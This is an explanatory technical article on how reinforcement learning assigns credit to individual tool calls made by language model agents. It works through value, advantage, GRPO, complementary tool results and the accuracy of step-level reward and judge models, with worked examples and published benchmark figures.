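# How language model agents learn from tool results that matter only in combination

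## How does a language model agent learn from its tool calls?

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. A tool might be a search engine, a command line or an online shop's website. A tool result is whatever a call returns, such as a list of search hits, the contents of a file or an error message. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make an agent better at some kind of task. They let the agent attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model so that the choices it made in the high-scoring attempts become more likely.

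Scoring the calls is the hard part, because many tool results become useful only after a later step combines them with something else. A score given when the call is made tends to miss that value, while one given at the end of the task covers all the calls together. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counted 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for dividing a final reward among the steps that led to it, and 31 of them are wholly or partly for agents.

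### One attempt from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program sends the model a prompt, and the model produces either a final response or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so earlier results stay available to the model, at least until the text grows too long and the program replaces it with a summary.

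An agent whose only tool is a search engine might be asked, "In which city was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?" The prompt contains this question and some instructions. The model writes a line of reasoning (it needs the architect's name first) and then a search query. The program runs the search and pastes in the results, which name Jørn Utzon. The model writes another line of reasoning and a second query, about Utzon's birthplace. The program pastes in those results, and the model answers "Copenhagen."

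A turn is one tool call, together with the reasoning before it and the result after it, so this attempt took two turns. (Bolin uses "turn" for a whole exchange with the user, which may include hundreds of tool calls.) The full record of an attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, is called a trajectory, or rollout.

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained search agents on trajectories of almost this form. The model puts its reasoning, queries and answer between separate pairs of markers, and the program puts retrieved text between a fourth pair. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a fixed sentence about rethinking and lets the model continue. The attempt ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a fixed limit on actions.

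In the Sydney example, the model wrote the reasoning, the two queries and the answer. The question and the two sets of hits came from outside the model. Training adjusts the model only on the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that it wrote. Jin and colleagues do this with a mask that labels each token of the trajectory 1 if the model generated it and 0 if the search engine supplied it. Only tokens labeled 1 enter the training objective.

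The reason is visible in the probability of a trajectory, which Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write as a product. For each turn k there are two factors:

π(aₖ | Hₖ) × P_env(oₖ | Hₖ, aₖ)

Here Hₖ is everything in the transcript before turn k, aₖ is what the model writes, and oₖ is what the tool returns. The model determines the first factor, and the environment determines the second. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which changing the model's weights affects only the π terms. For example, training can change which query the agent sends but not what is in the search engine's index.

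Without the mask, training would push the model towards or away from writing the web pages it had read. *Search-R1* gives stability as the reason for masking, and *ZeroSearch* (2025) measured the effect on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model averaged 36.07 over seven question-answering tests with retrieved text masked, and 34.53 without the mask. The difference is modest, and two of the seven tests showed none, but the training reward also fell substantially without the mask.

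Masked text still affects everything the model writes afterwards. But training can only reward the call that fetched a tool result or the later text that used it, so "credit for a tool result" is shorthand for credit given to that call or text.

### Outcome rewards and process feedback

An outcome reward is a score given once, at the end of a task, for whether the task succeeded. A short program can often compute it. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) lists a unit test and an exact-match check among the usual choices. Jin and colleagues use an exact-match program that extracts the agent's final answer and compares it with the gold answer, a verified correct answer that the agent does not see. If the gold answer is "Copenhagen", the agent gets 1 for "Copenhagen" and 0 for "Sydney". The reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct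 answer found by careful search.

Process feedback is any signal about the steps inside a trajectory, whether a number or a written comment. It often comes from a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. Training this model requires labelled steps, which people are slow to produce. Zhang describes how Math-Shepherd, an early system for mathematics, automated the labelling by sampling several continuations from each step of a solution and marking the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer.

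*DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows how to train with such scores. Its process reward model scores every step of every sampled solution, and the method then normalises the scores. Each token receives the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have normalised scores of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.6, tokens in the first step get +0.9, those in the second get +0.5, and those in the third get +0.6. So even with a score for each step, the training signal for an early step depends partly on later ones, although the step's own score still reflects how it looked at the time.

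### The credit assignment problem

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the final result, and it is much older than language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, posed it for programs that play chess or checkers, where a vast number of internal decisions lie behind a win. He argued that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only if the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another. He added that a machine whose decisions are that independent will be correspondingly weak at solving problems.

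A learning program by Friedberg, a cautionary case in 1961, tried to write 64-instruction computer programs. Whenever one worked, Friedberg's system strengthened each instruction in it. The system learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do something together, rather than to single instructions. A search agent faces a similar problem when two results answer a question only in combination.

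### Value, advantage and the temporal-difference error

Modern methods state the problem in terms of expected reward. The policy, written π, is the agent's current way of choosing actions, which training changes. A state s is the situation at some point in a trajectory; for an agent it includes the transcript so far and whatever the tools have changed, such as edited files. With a reward that arrives only at the end, two quantities follow:

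- The value V(s) is the expected final reward from state s if the current policy carries on.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected final reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the current policy carries on after that.

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average from the same point.

Suppose that on the Sydney question the agent searches for the architect half the time and succeeds in 70% of those attempts. The other half of the time it answers from memory and succeeds in 30%. The value at the start is 0.5, the average of the two success rates, so searching has an advantage of +0.2 and answering from memory has an advantage of −0.2.

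A policy gradient method samples attempts with the current policy, then adjusts the model's weights to make each token it wrote more likely if the token's advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. Larger advantages produce larger adjustments. REINFORCE, the simplest version, uses the whole final reward in place of each action's advantage. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, makes the update less noisy without changing its direction on average, but it doesn't help distinguish between actions within an attempt.

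For that, one needs to know how the agent's prospects changed along the way. The temporal-difference error compares two neighbouring states:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it, r is any reward received during the step, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If there is no reward before the last step and γ is 1, the error for each earlier step is V(s′) − V(s), the change in expected success.

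In the Sydney example, suppose the first search returns Utzon's name three times out of four, which raises the value to 0.8, and otherwise returns junk, which lowers it to 0.4. The temporal-difference error is +0.3 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the errors average +0.2, which is the advantage of searching. A single error therefore reflects both the quality of the call and luck in what the tool returned.

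Suppose the first search goes well, the second raises the value to 0.95, and the answer is right. The errors are then +0.3, +0.15 and +0.05. They add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.5, so the amount by which the attempt beat expectations is divided among the steps. The first search gets the largest share, even though the agent still could not answer the question after it, because value depends on what the agent usually does next, and this agent usually goes on to look up the birthplace.

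V cannot be observed directly. One can estimate it by restarting the agent many times from the same point, which takes a lot of compute, or by training a critic, a model that predicts the value at each point.

### GRPO: comparing whole attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a model without a critic. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less memory and compute. PPO is a standard method whose critic is typically about as large as the model being trained. The critic is also hard to train, because it must be accurate at every token but usually only the last token carries a reward.

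GRPO instead samples a group of attempts at the same task and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token the model wrote in that attempt gets the same Aᵢ.

With four attempts and rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. Subtracting it gives every step of a successful attempt an advantage of +0.5 and every step of a failed one −0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, turns these into +1 and −1. If only one of the four attempts succeeds, the mean is 0.25, so before the division the steps of that attempt get +0.75 and those of the three failures get −0.25. A success therefore gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the reward-driven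 update.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and describes this as following recent practice. Group sizes also vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, whereas *Back to the Definition* (2026) used groups of 8 for household and shopping tasks. In both, "group relative" means relative to other whole attempts. The formula does not distinguish between steps, so a sound first search in a failed attempt gets the same negative advantage as the mistake that caused the failure.

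*DeepSeekMath*'s version also averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token in an attempt ten times as long has a tenth of the weight.

### How far one score has to stretch

Trajectory lengths vary widely between kinds of task. In *ATOD* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO averaged 2.5 turns on search questions, 6.2 on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 19 on ALFWorld (a set of household tasks played out in text).

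Software tasks take longer. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, compared frontier models on 110 Python tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 tool calls, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31.3 at low reasoning effort and 54.4 at the highest setting tested, so length depends on the agent's configuration as well as the task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found medians of 70 to 74 turns for the largest Nemotron-3 model on SWE-Bench, a test built from real software issues. The median rose to 108 when the researchers removed the planning step. The same change cut a smaller Nemotron model's runs from about 40 turns to 5, and over two thirds of those runs stopped without editing anything.

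Agents make far more tool calls on larger projects. The trajectories in *3DCodeFactory* (2026), a training set for agents that write code for 3D scenes, average 413.6 tool calls and about 1.1 million tokens. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 868 commands per task, and its longest run reached 1,978 turns.

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. For a search question, that bit is the only feedback on two or three decisions, and for a long software task it would have to serve for hundreds. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a binary reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task. That estimate fits a task in which each of the 100 calls contributes a little. If one call determines the reward, its effect is as large as in a single-turn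 task, and the noise comes from the other 99 calls, which training makes more or less likely along with it.

Many training experiments are at the short end of this range. *Back to the Definition* allowed at most 50 steps in ALFWorld, 15 in WebShop and 4 turns for search questions. Tao and colleagues observe that strong agents can solve the common multi-step search tests in only a few turns, so they built deeper synthetic questions for training. With four turns, even a crude division of credit can't be very wrong, so a method that does well there hasn't been tested on most of the problem.

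## Why can a tool result be worthless alone and decisive in combination?

The smallest version of the problem needs two tool calls. An agent has to decide whether two records match. Each record independently contains either A or B with equal probability. The agent opens each record with a separate call, then answers "match" or "no match", and gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Without opening either record, the agent can only guess, so it is right half the time. If it opens only the first record and finds an A, the second is still equally likely to contain A or B, so the agent is still right half the time, whichever answer it gives. The same is true if it opens only the second record, but with both records it is always right.

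The immediate gain of a result is how much it improves the answer the agent could give without further calls. In this example, the gain is 0 for whichever record the agent opens first and 0.5 for the other. Reversing the order swaps the gains, although the agent ends up with the same two results.

The first record alone is worth exactly zero because the coins are fair. If each record contains A 60% of the time, the agent's chance of being right is 0.52 with no records, 0.6 with one and 1 with both. At 90%, the figures are 0.82, 0.9 and 1. So an agent that already knows something about what the records are likely to contain would gain a little from the first one.

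Three questions about the first result are easy to confuse:

- **Does it inform the agent about the answer?** No. A match is exactly as likely after the call as before it.
- **Does it make a better next action possible?** Yes. Opening the second record had an immediate gain of 0 before the first call, and has a gain of 0.5 after it.
- **Does it show a trainer whether the call was good?** Not by itself. The result is the same A whether the agent goes on to open the second record or stops and guesses. Even a trainer who knows that the gold answer is "match" learns nothing from the A, since the probability of that answer hasn't moved.

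### How much credit does the first call deserve?

Advantages, unlike immediate gains, take account of what the agent does next. Suppose the agent opens the first record with probability q and otherwise guesses. Once it has opened the first record, it opens the second with probability p and otherwise guesses. The value at each point is then:

- after both records: 1
- after the first record: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p
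- at the start: q × (0.5 + 0.5p) + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5pq

The advantage of each call is the value after it minus the value before it, because it makes no difference here whether a record turns out to contain A or B. The first call's advantage is therefore 0.5p(1 − q), and the second's is 0.5(1 − p). With q = 0.5, an agent that rarely follows up and an agent that usually does compare like this:

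| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0.525 | 0.725 |
| Value after the first record | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Advantage of the first call | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Advantage of the second call | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Immediate gains, in order | 0, then 0.5 | 0, then 0.5 |

When p is 0.1, the first call hardly improves the agent's chance of success, because the agent usually fails to use the result. When p is 0.9, the first call almost guarantees success, so it gets most of the credit. The immediate gains are the same in both columns.

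So the first result is worthless only if we measure its value as though the agent will answer straight away. The credit the first call deserves depends on how well the agent can use what it returned. If p is 0, the call has an advantage of 0, because opening one record and then guessing is no better than guessing without opening any.

This makes the behaviour slow to learn from scratch. If p and q are both 0.1, the agent opens both records in 1 attempt out of 100 and succeeds 50.5% of the time. The first call has an advantage of only 0.045. The second has an advantage of 0.45, but the agent gets to decide whether to make it in only a tenth of its attempts. The first call becomes more valuable as the agent learns to follow up, so a score assigned to it once, early in training, would soon be too low.

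A call can be important even when its advantage is small. At p = 0.9, skipping the second call would cut the agent's chance of being right from 1 to 0.5. The advantage is small because the agent already makes the call nine times out of ten. Other definitions of credit give different values. If credit is the drop in the chance of being right when a record is removed from a completed attempt, each record gets 0.5. Each gets 0.25 under Shapley values, which average a record's contribution over both orders.

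### Four kinds of dependence between calls

**Two facts to compare.** The two records are one example, and real questions can have the same form. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent called InfoReasoner and published some of its attempts in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. One question was whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. The agent searched for both names at once. The hits described *Popular Mechanics* as a magazine but "Instinct" as a song by the band Crowded House, and the agent answered "No" when the right answer was "Yes".

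The training method scored that search at −0.915 because its results made the model less likely to give the right answer. Hu and colleagues present this as a useful penalty for misleading evidence, which seems fair for the page about the song. But the search also established one of the two facts the agent needed, and a follow-up search for a magazine called *Instinct* might have supplied the other.

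**An identifier for the next call.** Another question was where the band behind the album *Love Bites* was formed. InfoReasoner's first search returned the band's name, Buzzcocks, and its second used that name to find the city, Bolton. A band's name can't answer a question about a city, but the agent needed it to write the second query, so these searches, unlike the two records, have a natural order.

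*Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring difficulty for agents that analyse data, which is that the best next step depends on observations that exist only after an earlier tool has run. The paper describes PV-SQL, a system that sends tentative database queries and uses the resulting errors to discover where its assumptions about the tables are wrong. A failed query is useless as an answer, but its error can help the agent write a query that works.

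Suppose three answers are equally likely and each call checks one of them. If the first check rules out a candidate, the agent's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the second check rules out another, the chance rises to 1. The gains are 1/6 and 1/2, so the second check looks three times as useful as the first. The gain also depends on luck. If the first check had confirmed its candidate, the gain would have been 2/3, even though the agent's decision to make that check would have been the same.

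**A change of state.** An agent may log in to a website, install a software package or create a file that a later command needs. The tool result may be only a confirmation message with little bearing on the final answer, but the call is valuable because of what the agent can now do. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that decisions in digital work often depend on states that earlier actions have established, as well as on evidence in related files and records. Testing whether a model answers the question better after seeing the confirmation message would not measure the value of the call.

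Changes of state also make mistakes hard to trace. Zhou and colleagues point out that an explicit error is often a symptom of an earlier mistake and gives little evidence about which step caused it. A data task can also finish without any error and produce a plausible result from a flawed assumption. In such cases, the trainer's question is hard to answer even after the attempt is over.

### Complements and substitutes

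In decision theory, as Ronald Howard set out in 1966, the value of a piece of information is the amount by which it raises the expected payoff of the decision-maker's best choice. Information that would not change any choice has no value.

This theory gives the first record two different values, depending on which choices are still open. The record is worth 0 if the agent must answer immediately, and 0.5 if the agent can still open the second record, because the agent's best plan then succeeds every time instead of half the time. Immediate gain is the value of information calculated as if the final answer were the only choice left.

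Two results are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and substitutes if they are worth less. The two records are complements because they are worth 0.5 together and 0 each alone. Two web pages that both give Jørn Utzon's birthplace are substitutes, because an agent that has read one gets almost nothing from the other.

In information theory, *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) divides the information that two sources provide about a target into three parts. Unique information is available from only one of the sources, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from the two together. The paper's example of pure synergy is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when its two binary inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Each input alone provides no information about the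 output, but together they determine it. The question about matching records has the same structure, since each record alone provides 0 bits about the answer and the pair provides 1 bit.

Most pairs of results are mixtures. An older measure, interaction information, takes what two sources provide together and subtracts what each provides alone. Williams and Beer show that this mixes up synergy and redundancy, so that one can hide the other. One of their examples is equivalent to checking two of three equally likely candidates. The two checks together provide 1.58 bits, which divide as follows:

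- 0.33 bits unique to each check
- 0.58 bits that either check provides
- 0.33 bits that only the combination provides

Synergy minus redundancy is about −0.25, so the pair looks like a case of overlap, even though a fifth of the information is available only when the agent has both results.

Bits and payoffs can also disagree. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, use a strict definition: two signals are complements only if each becomes more valuable when the other is available *in all decision problems*. The two records meet this standard for decisions that depend only on whether the records match, because one record alone can never improve such a decision. The two candidate checks do not meet it. Their relationship changes with the way the final answer is scored:

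| Scoring rule | Expected score with no checks, one, both | Gains | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 1/3 | Neither |
| 1 if right, −2 if wrong, 0 for declining to answer | 0, 1/3, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | Complements |
| 1 for naming any candidate that is *not* the answer | 2/3, 1, 1 | 1/3, 0 | Substitutes |

These gains are averages over lucky and unlucky checks, so the first row differs from the 1/6 and 1/2 that apply when both checks rule a candidate out. In the second row, the penalty makes it sensible for the agent to decline to answer until it is certain, and one check usually leaves two candidates. A trainer who starts to penalise wrong answers can therefore turn separately useful calls into complements without changing the tools or the questions.

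### When is it enough to look one step ahead?

A greedy agent always makes the call with the largest expected immediate gain. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, worked out when this simple strategy does well. The key condition is diminishing returns. For a fixed collection of items, a function f has this property, called submodularity, if

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

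whenever the set A is contained in the larger set B and e is not in B. In words, adding an item to a small collection helps at least as much as adding it to a larger one. Adaptive submodularity extends the condition to an agent that sees the result of each choice before making the next. If it holds, and extra items never reduce the expected payoff, the greedy strategy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy achieves with the same number of choices.

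The two records break the condition because opening the second adds 0 to the value of an empty collection but 0.5 to the value of one that already contains the first. A greedy agent expects to gain 0 from opening either record first, so if calls carry even a tiny penalty, it will open neither.

Golovin and Krause also give a condition that helps identify the safe cases. Their sensor example uses noisy readings to learn the temperatures across a building. The information from these readings has diminishing returns if the readings are independent of one another once the true temperatures are known. Two thermometers in one room meet this condition. Their readings agree because they measure the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, one reading doesn't help predict the other.

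The two records, by contrast, are independent at first, but for someone who knows that they match, an A in the first guarantees an A in the second. A rough test for any pair of tool results is whether seeing one would help predict the other if the answer were already known. If it would, the two results together may provide more information about the answer than the sum of what each provides alone; if it wouldn't, they can't. This test applies only to information measured in bits. For someone who knows the answer, neither of the two candidate checks helps predict the other, but they still become complements in payoff when wrong answers are penalised.

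A trainer might avoid the problem by rewarding the elimination of possibilities instead of progress on the answer. Golovin and Krause prove that this measure is adaptive submodular. The two records have four possible combinations: AA, AB, BA and BB. Opening the first record eliminates half of the total probability and opening the second eliminates another quarter, so the first call now gets the larger share of the credit. But opening an irrelevant third record would also halve the remaining possibilities, so it would earn credit too. The measure works only if the trainer knows in advance which facts the answer depends on, and for many tasks finding that out is part of the work.

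A greedy agent can fail in the identifier case even when there is no synergy in the payoff. Suppose one of 100 boxes contains a prize, a note gives that box's number, and the agent can take two actions. Reading the note wins nothing by itself, while opening a random box has a 1% chance of winning, so a greedy agent opens two boxes and wins 2% of the time. An agent that reads the note and then opens the right box always wins.

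Golovin and Krause prove that without adaptive submodularity, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a tiny share of the best strategy's reward. For n available items, the share it can guarantee shrinks almost as fast as 1/n. This is true even when the items' contributions to the payoff just add up, as they do with the boxes.

This is a worst-case result about arbitrary problems, which language models don't face. A model can use background knowledge, such as that architects have birthplaces and that a search for a person's name will probably return theirs. In the terms of the example, it can often recognise a note. The theorem does rule out a general rule for choosing or scoring calls that is based only on immediate gain and still works well on every problem.

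### Do search agents really depend on combinations?

Hu and colleagues measured this effect for the *Love Bites* question. They gave the model only the page that identifies the band, only the page that shows where Buzzcocks formed, or both, and estimated how much each raised the log probability of the right answer. The second page typically raised it more than the first. Both pages together raised it by more than the sum of their separate gains.

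This test is demanding on a logarithmic scale. If one page doubles the probability of the right answer and another quadruples it, the pair has to raise it more than eightfold to exceed the sum of their separate logarithmic gains. So the pages were clearly complements for this model, but the comparison covers only one question.

A broader experiment varied the number of search turns an agent could take, from one to eight. Hu and colleagues used HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two sets of questions designed to require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They tested both InfoReasoner and Search-R1, and measured the percentage of exact matches:

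| Turns allowed | HotpotQA, InfoReasoner | HotpotQA, Search-R1 | 2Wiki, InfoReasoner | 2Wiki, Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 32.4 | 30.2 | 19.4 |
| Plateau | 42.6 (by 4 turns) | 34.6 (by 6 turns) | 39.5 (by 4 turns) | 30.1 (by 4 turns) |

We would expect the jump from one turn to two if single results were nearly worthless and pairs were decisive. Hu and colleagues conclude that searching over several turns is essential for such questions.

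However, the one-turn scores are suspiciously low. In the same paper, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered without searching scored 14.9% on HotpotQA and 24.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA. A search result that merely failed to help should not push a trained agent down to 1.6%, and it would be odd for two differently trained agents to get exactly the same score.

A more likely explanation is that the limit often cut the agents off before they could answer. In Hu and colleagues' training algorithm, each turn is either a search or an answer, so an agent that spends its only turn searching never answers and scores 0. If the evaluation counted turns the same way, a limit of two would allow one search and then an answer, and most of the jump would come from being able to answer at all. A second search could help only when the limit was above two turns, where InfoReasoner gained 1.2 points on HotpotQA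 and 9.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

Other explanations are possible. Training allowed up to two search turns, so the agents had learned to behave as though a second turn was available. A second search can also be a retry. If an agent needs only one page and each search independently has a 60% chance of finding it, two searches will find it 84% of the time, but as substitutes for each other. A better test would require an answer after every search and would also supply each result without the other, as the *Love Bites* comparison did. Work on IG-Search, another training method for search agents, found that the first search tends to carry most of the information, so early results are often useful alone.

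A question may be labeled "multi-hop", meaning that its answer requires linking facts from several passages, even when a single piece of evidence is enough. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 training questions with this label from Dr. Zero, a system in which one model writes questions for another to answer. A judge model found that 88 of them could be answered from a single component of the evidence.

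Qian and colleagues built a question generator that tries to prevent this. It gets a reward only if the full evidence makes the right answer more likely than any of the tested shortcuts does, including each passage by itself, a single search, and no evidence. In a matched sample of its questions, the single-component rate was 5%. The check on individual passages seems to help the agent that later trains on the questions. Without that check, the agent's average exact match over seven test sets fell from 37.5% to 32.1%.

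Even this test doesn't show that the passages are complements, because it compares the full evidence with the best single passage rather than with the sum of the separate gains. Suppose two unreliable pages give the same fact. Either one raises the chance of a right answer from 0.5 to 0.8, and both together raise it to 0.9. The question passes the test because the full evidence beats each page alone, but the pages are substitutes, since their joint gain of 0.4 is less than the 0.6 total of their separate gains.

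## Can a tool call be judged fairly on its own?

A trainer could avoid waiting for the end of an attempt by scoring each call as soon as the tool returns. This would help most on long tasks, where a single final reward has to cover hundreds of calls. Four signals are available at that point: whether the call ran, whether it matches a recorded reference call, whether the result looks relevant, and whether a judge model (a language model that grades the agent's work) approves. Each can be wrong in both directions:

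| Signal | A good call that scores low | A useless call that scores high |
|---|---|---|
| The call ran | A trial database query that fails, but whose error gives the real name of a column | A search that runs perfectly and repeats one from two turns ago |
| The call matches a reference | The reference search in different words | The reference search, made after another page has already supplied the fact |
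| The result looks relevant | A search for an album that returns a band's name, when the question asks for a city | A second page that gives Utzon's birthplace |
| A judge approves | A change of directory that only the next command needs | A search with a convincing explanation, for a page that doesn't exist |

### Matching a reference call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, built one of the early scoring rules of this kind. Their training data contains the right call for every step. A model's call earns up to 1 point for the tool's name, up to 1 for the parameter names, and 1 for each parameter value that matches exactly. The score is then

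6 × (points earned / points available) − 3

plus 1 if the output has the right format, so it runs from −3 to 4.

Suppose the reference call is a search with one parameter, the query "Jørn Utzon birthplace". An exact copy scores 4. The query "where was Jørn Utzon born" scores 2, because it earns 2 out of 3 points for matching the tool and the parameter name but not the value. An unrelated search for banana recipes also scores 2, for the same reason.

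Reference matching handles preparatory calls well. If the reference attempt opens both records in the matching problem, opening the first one earns full marks even though its immediate gain is 0, because whoever recorded the reference knew what the call was for. *ToolRL* trains the model to maximise only the immediate reward at each step, on the grounds that a correct call is available for every step. The score is fair as long as the reference is the only sensible way to solve the problem.

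The method splits each multi-step record into separate exercises. The model reads the recorded conversation up to some point and writes only the next step, so it gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a similar baseline that never runs the tools during training, because the reward depends only on the text of the call.

In *ToolRL*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 4,000 examples rose from 42.0% to 58.4% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard (BFCL), a broad test of tool use, and from 4.3% to 18.1% on its multi-turn part. A 3-billion-parameter model rose from 33.0% to 53.0% overall, but only from 1.0% to 3.8% on multi-turn tasks. We would expect these results if the models had learned to write good calls but not to chain them. The results don't prove this, because *ToolRL* doesn't compare them with a model trained on whole attempts,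 and small models may do badly on multi-turn tasks however they are trained. Some of the skill did carry over to multi-hop questions answered with a search tool and scored only on the final answer, where the 3-billion-parameter model improved from 52% to 60%.

*StepTool* (2024) had already pointed out that a correct call does not guarantee progress. It scores each step on whether the call succeeded and how much it contributed to the overall solution. Rules check details such as tool and parameter names, and GPT-4 helps label the steps. The contribution score is a judgment rather than a match against a recorded solution, so it can give credit for an unrecorded route.

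Among later designs, *MATCH* (2026) lists one that gives all-or-nothing rewards, one that changes how strict the matching is as training proceeds, and one that penalises inefficient use of calls. That penalty could discourage useful preparation, since a call with no immediate gain would seem wasteful.

### Getting the score to the right tokens

A correct score for a call teaches the agent about that call only if training applies it to the tokens that made the call. Suppose a judge gives the three calls in an attempt +1, 0 and −1. A trainer could use these scores in at least three ways:

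| Use of the scores | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call gets the average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each call gets its own score | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each call gets its own score plus all later ones | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The average gives the trainer some information about the attempt, but it doesn't show which call was good. Separate scores reach the right tokens but ignore how later steps use a result. Adding later scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, would credit the first of the two records for what the second achieves. It would also give the same credit to an irrelevant earlier call, and here a mistake two turns later cancels the credit for a good first call.

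*Choosing Before Acting* (2026) uses a version of StepTool as a baseline, but derives the step rewards from reference trajectories and combines them with the task reward before GRPO training. A weak result for that baseline might reflect how it combines these rewards rather than the idea of scoring steps.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, tried both averaged and separate scores. Their judge reads a finished attempt by a computer-use agent, which clicks and types on a screen. The judge assigns each step to one of nine classes, each with a fixed score, from +0.15 for completing a sub-goal to −0.15 for a wrong action.

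These labels depend partly on later steps. A step counts as a wrong action only if a later step uses its result or if it makes the final result wrong, and a repeated action is "meaningless" only if no later step needs it. But the top class explicitly excludes preparatory steps, so logging in to a site would normally count as "neutral" and score 0, even if every later step depended on it.

In the default version, the reward for an attempt is a score for the whole attempt plus twice the average step score, and GRPO gives every step the same advantage. Adding the step scores raised the success rate on held-out presentation-editing tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Wan and colleagues then gave each step its own score on top of the shared reward. Across two models and three kinds of task, the change in success rate ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain. Both extremes came from the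 same 12 test tasks, with different models.

The step scores helped when they improved the comparison between attempts, but did not reliably help when they had to distinguish steps within one attempt. Errors in the labels are a plausible reason, since averaging the scores dilutes these errors but using each score separately does not. On a test with 5,634 human-labelled steps, only 44.5% of the steps that the trained judge flagged as errors were actually errors, and it found only a third of the real ones.

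### How accurate are judge models?

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested judges on tool use more broadly. They collected 1,000 attempts by five models at 200 tasks, which covered multi-hop questions, web research, multi-turn tool use and customer-service conversations. Human experts labelled all 8,509 agent steps:

- +1 for a correct step that clearly advances the task
- 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as visiting a valid address that returns an error
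- −1 for a wrong or harmful step

Two experts labelled each attempt separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps, then settled the rest by discussion. They could consult official solutions and labels from three language models. A different group relabelled 100 attempts without the model labels and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so the model labels probably had some influence on the experts' labels but did not determine them.

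Under the labelling rule, once a step is wrong, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something independent. For example, if an agent misidentifies the architect of a building, a well-worded search for the wrong person's birthplace gets −1. This stops the agent from getting credit for competent work based on a mistake, but it is a harsh judgment of the search itself, because the error was in an earlier step.

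Fan and colleagues tested the rule by using judges to choose the best of eight attempts at each research question. Without the rule, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third. These figures are all multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions. If so, the two smaller changes amount to two or three answers each.

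The best of the 20 judge models, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps and correctly located the first error, or its absence, in 65.8% of attempts. The best open model scored 68.5% and 52.0%. Based on the benchmark's label proportions, a judge that gave every step +1 would get a little over 60% of steps right, and several of the open models did worse.

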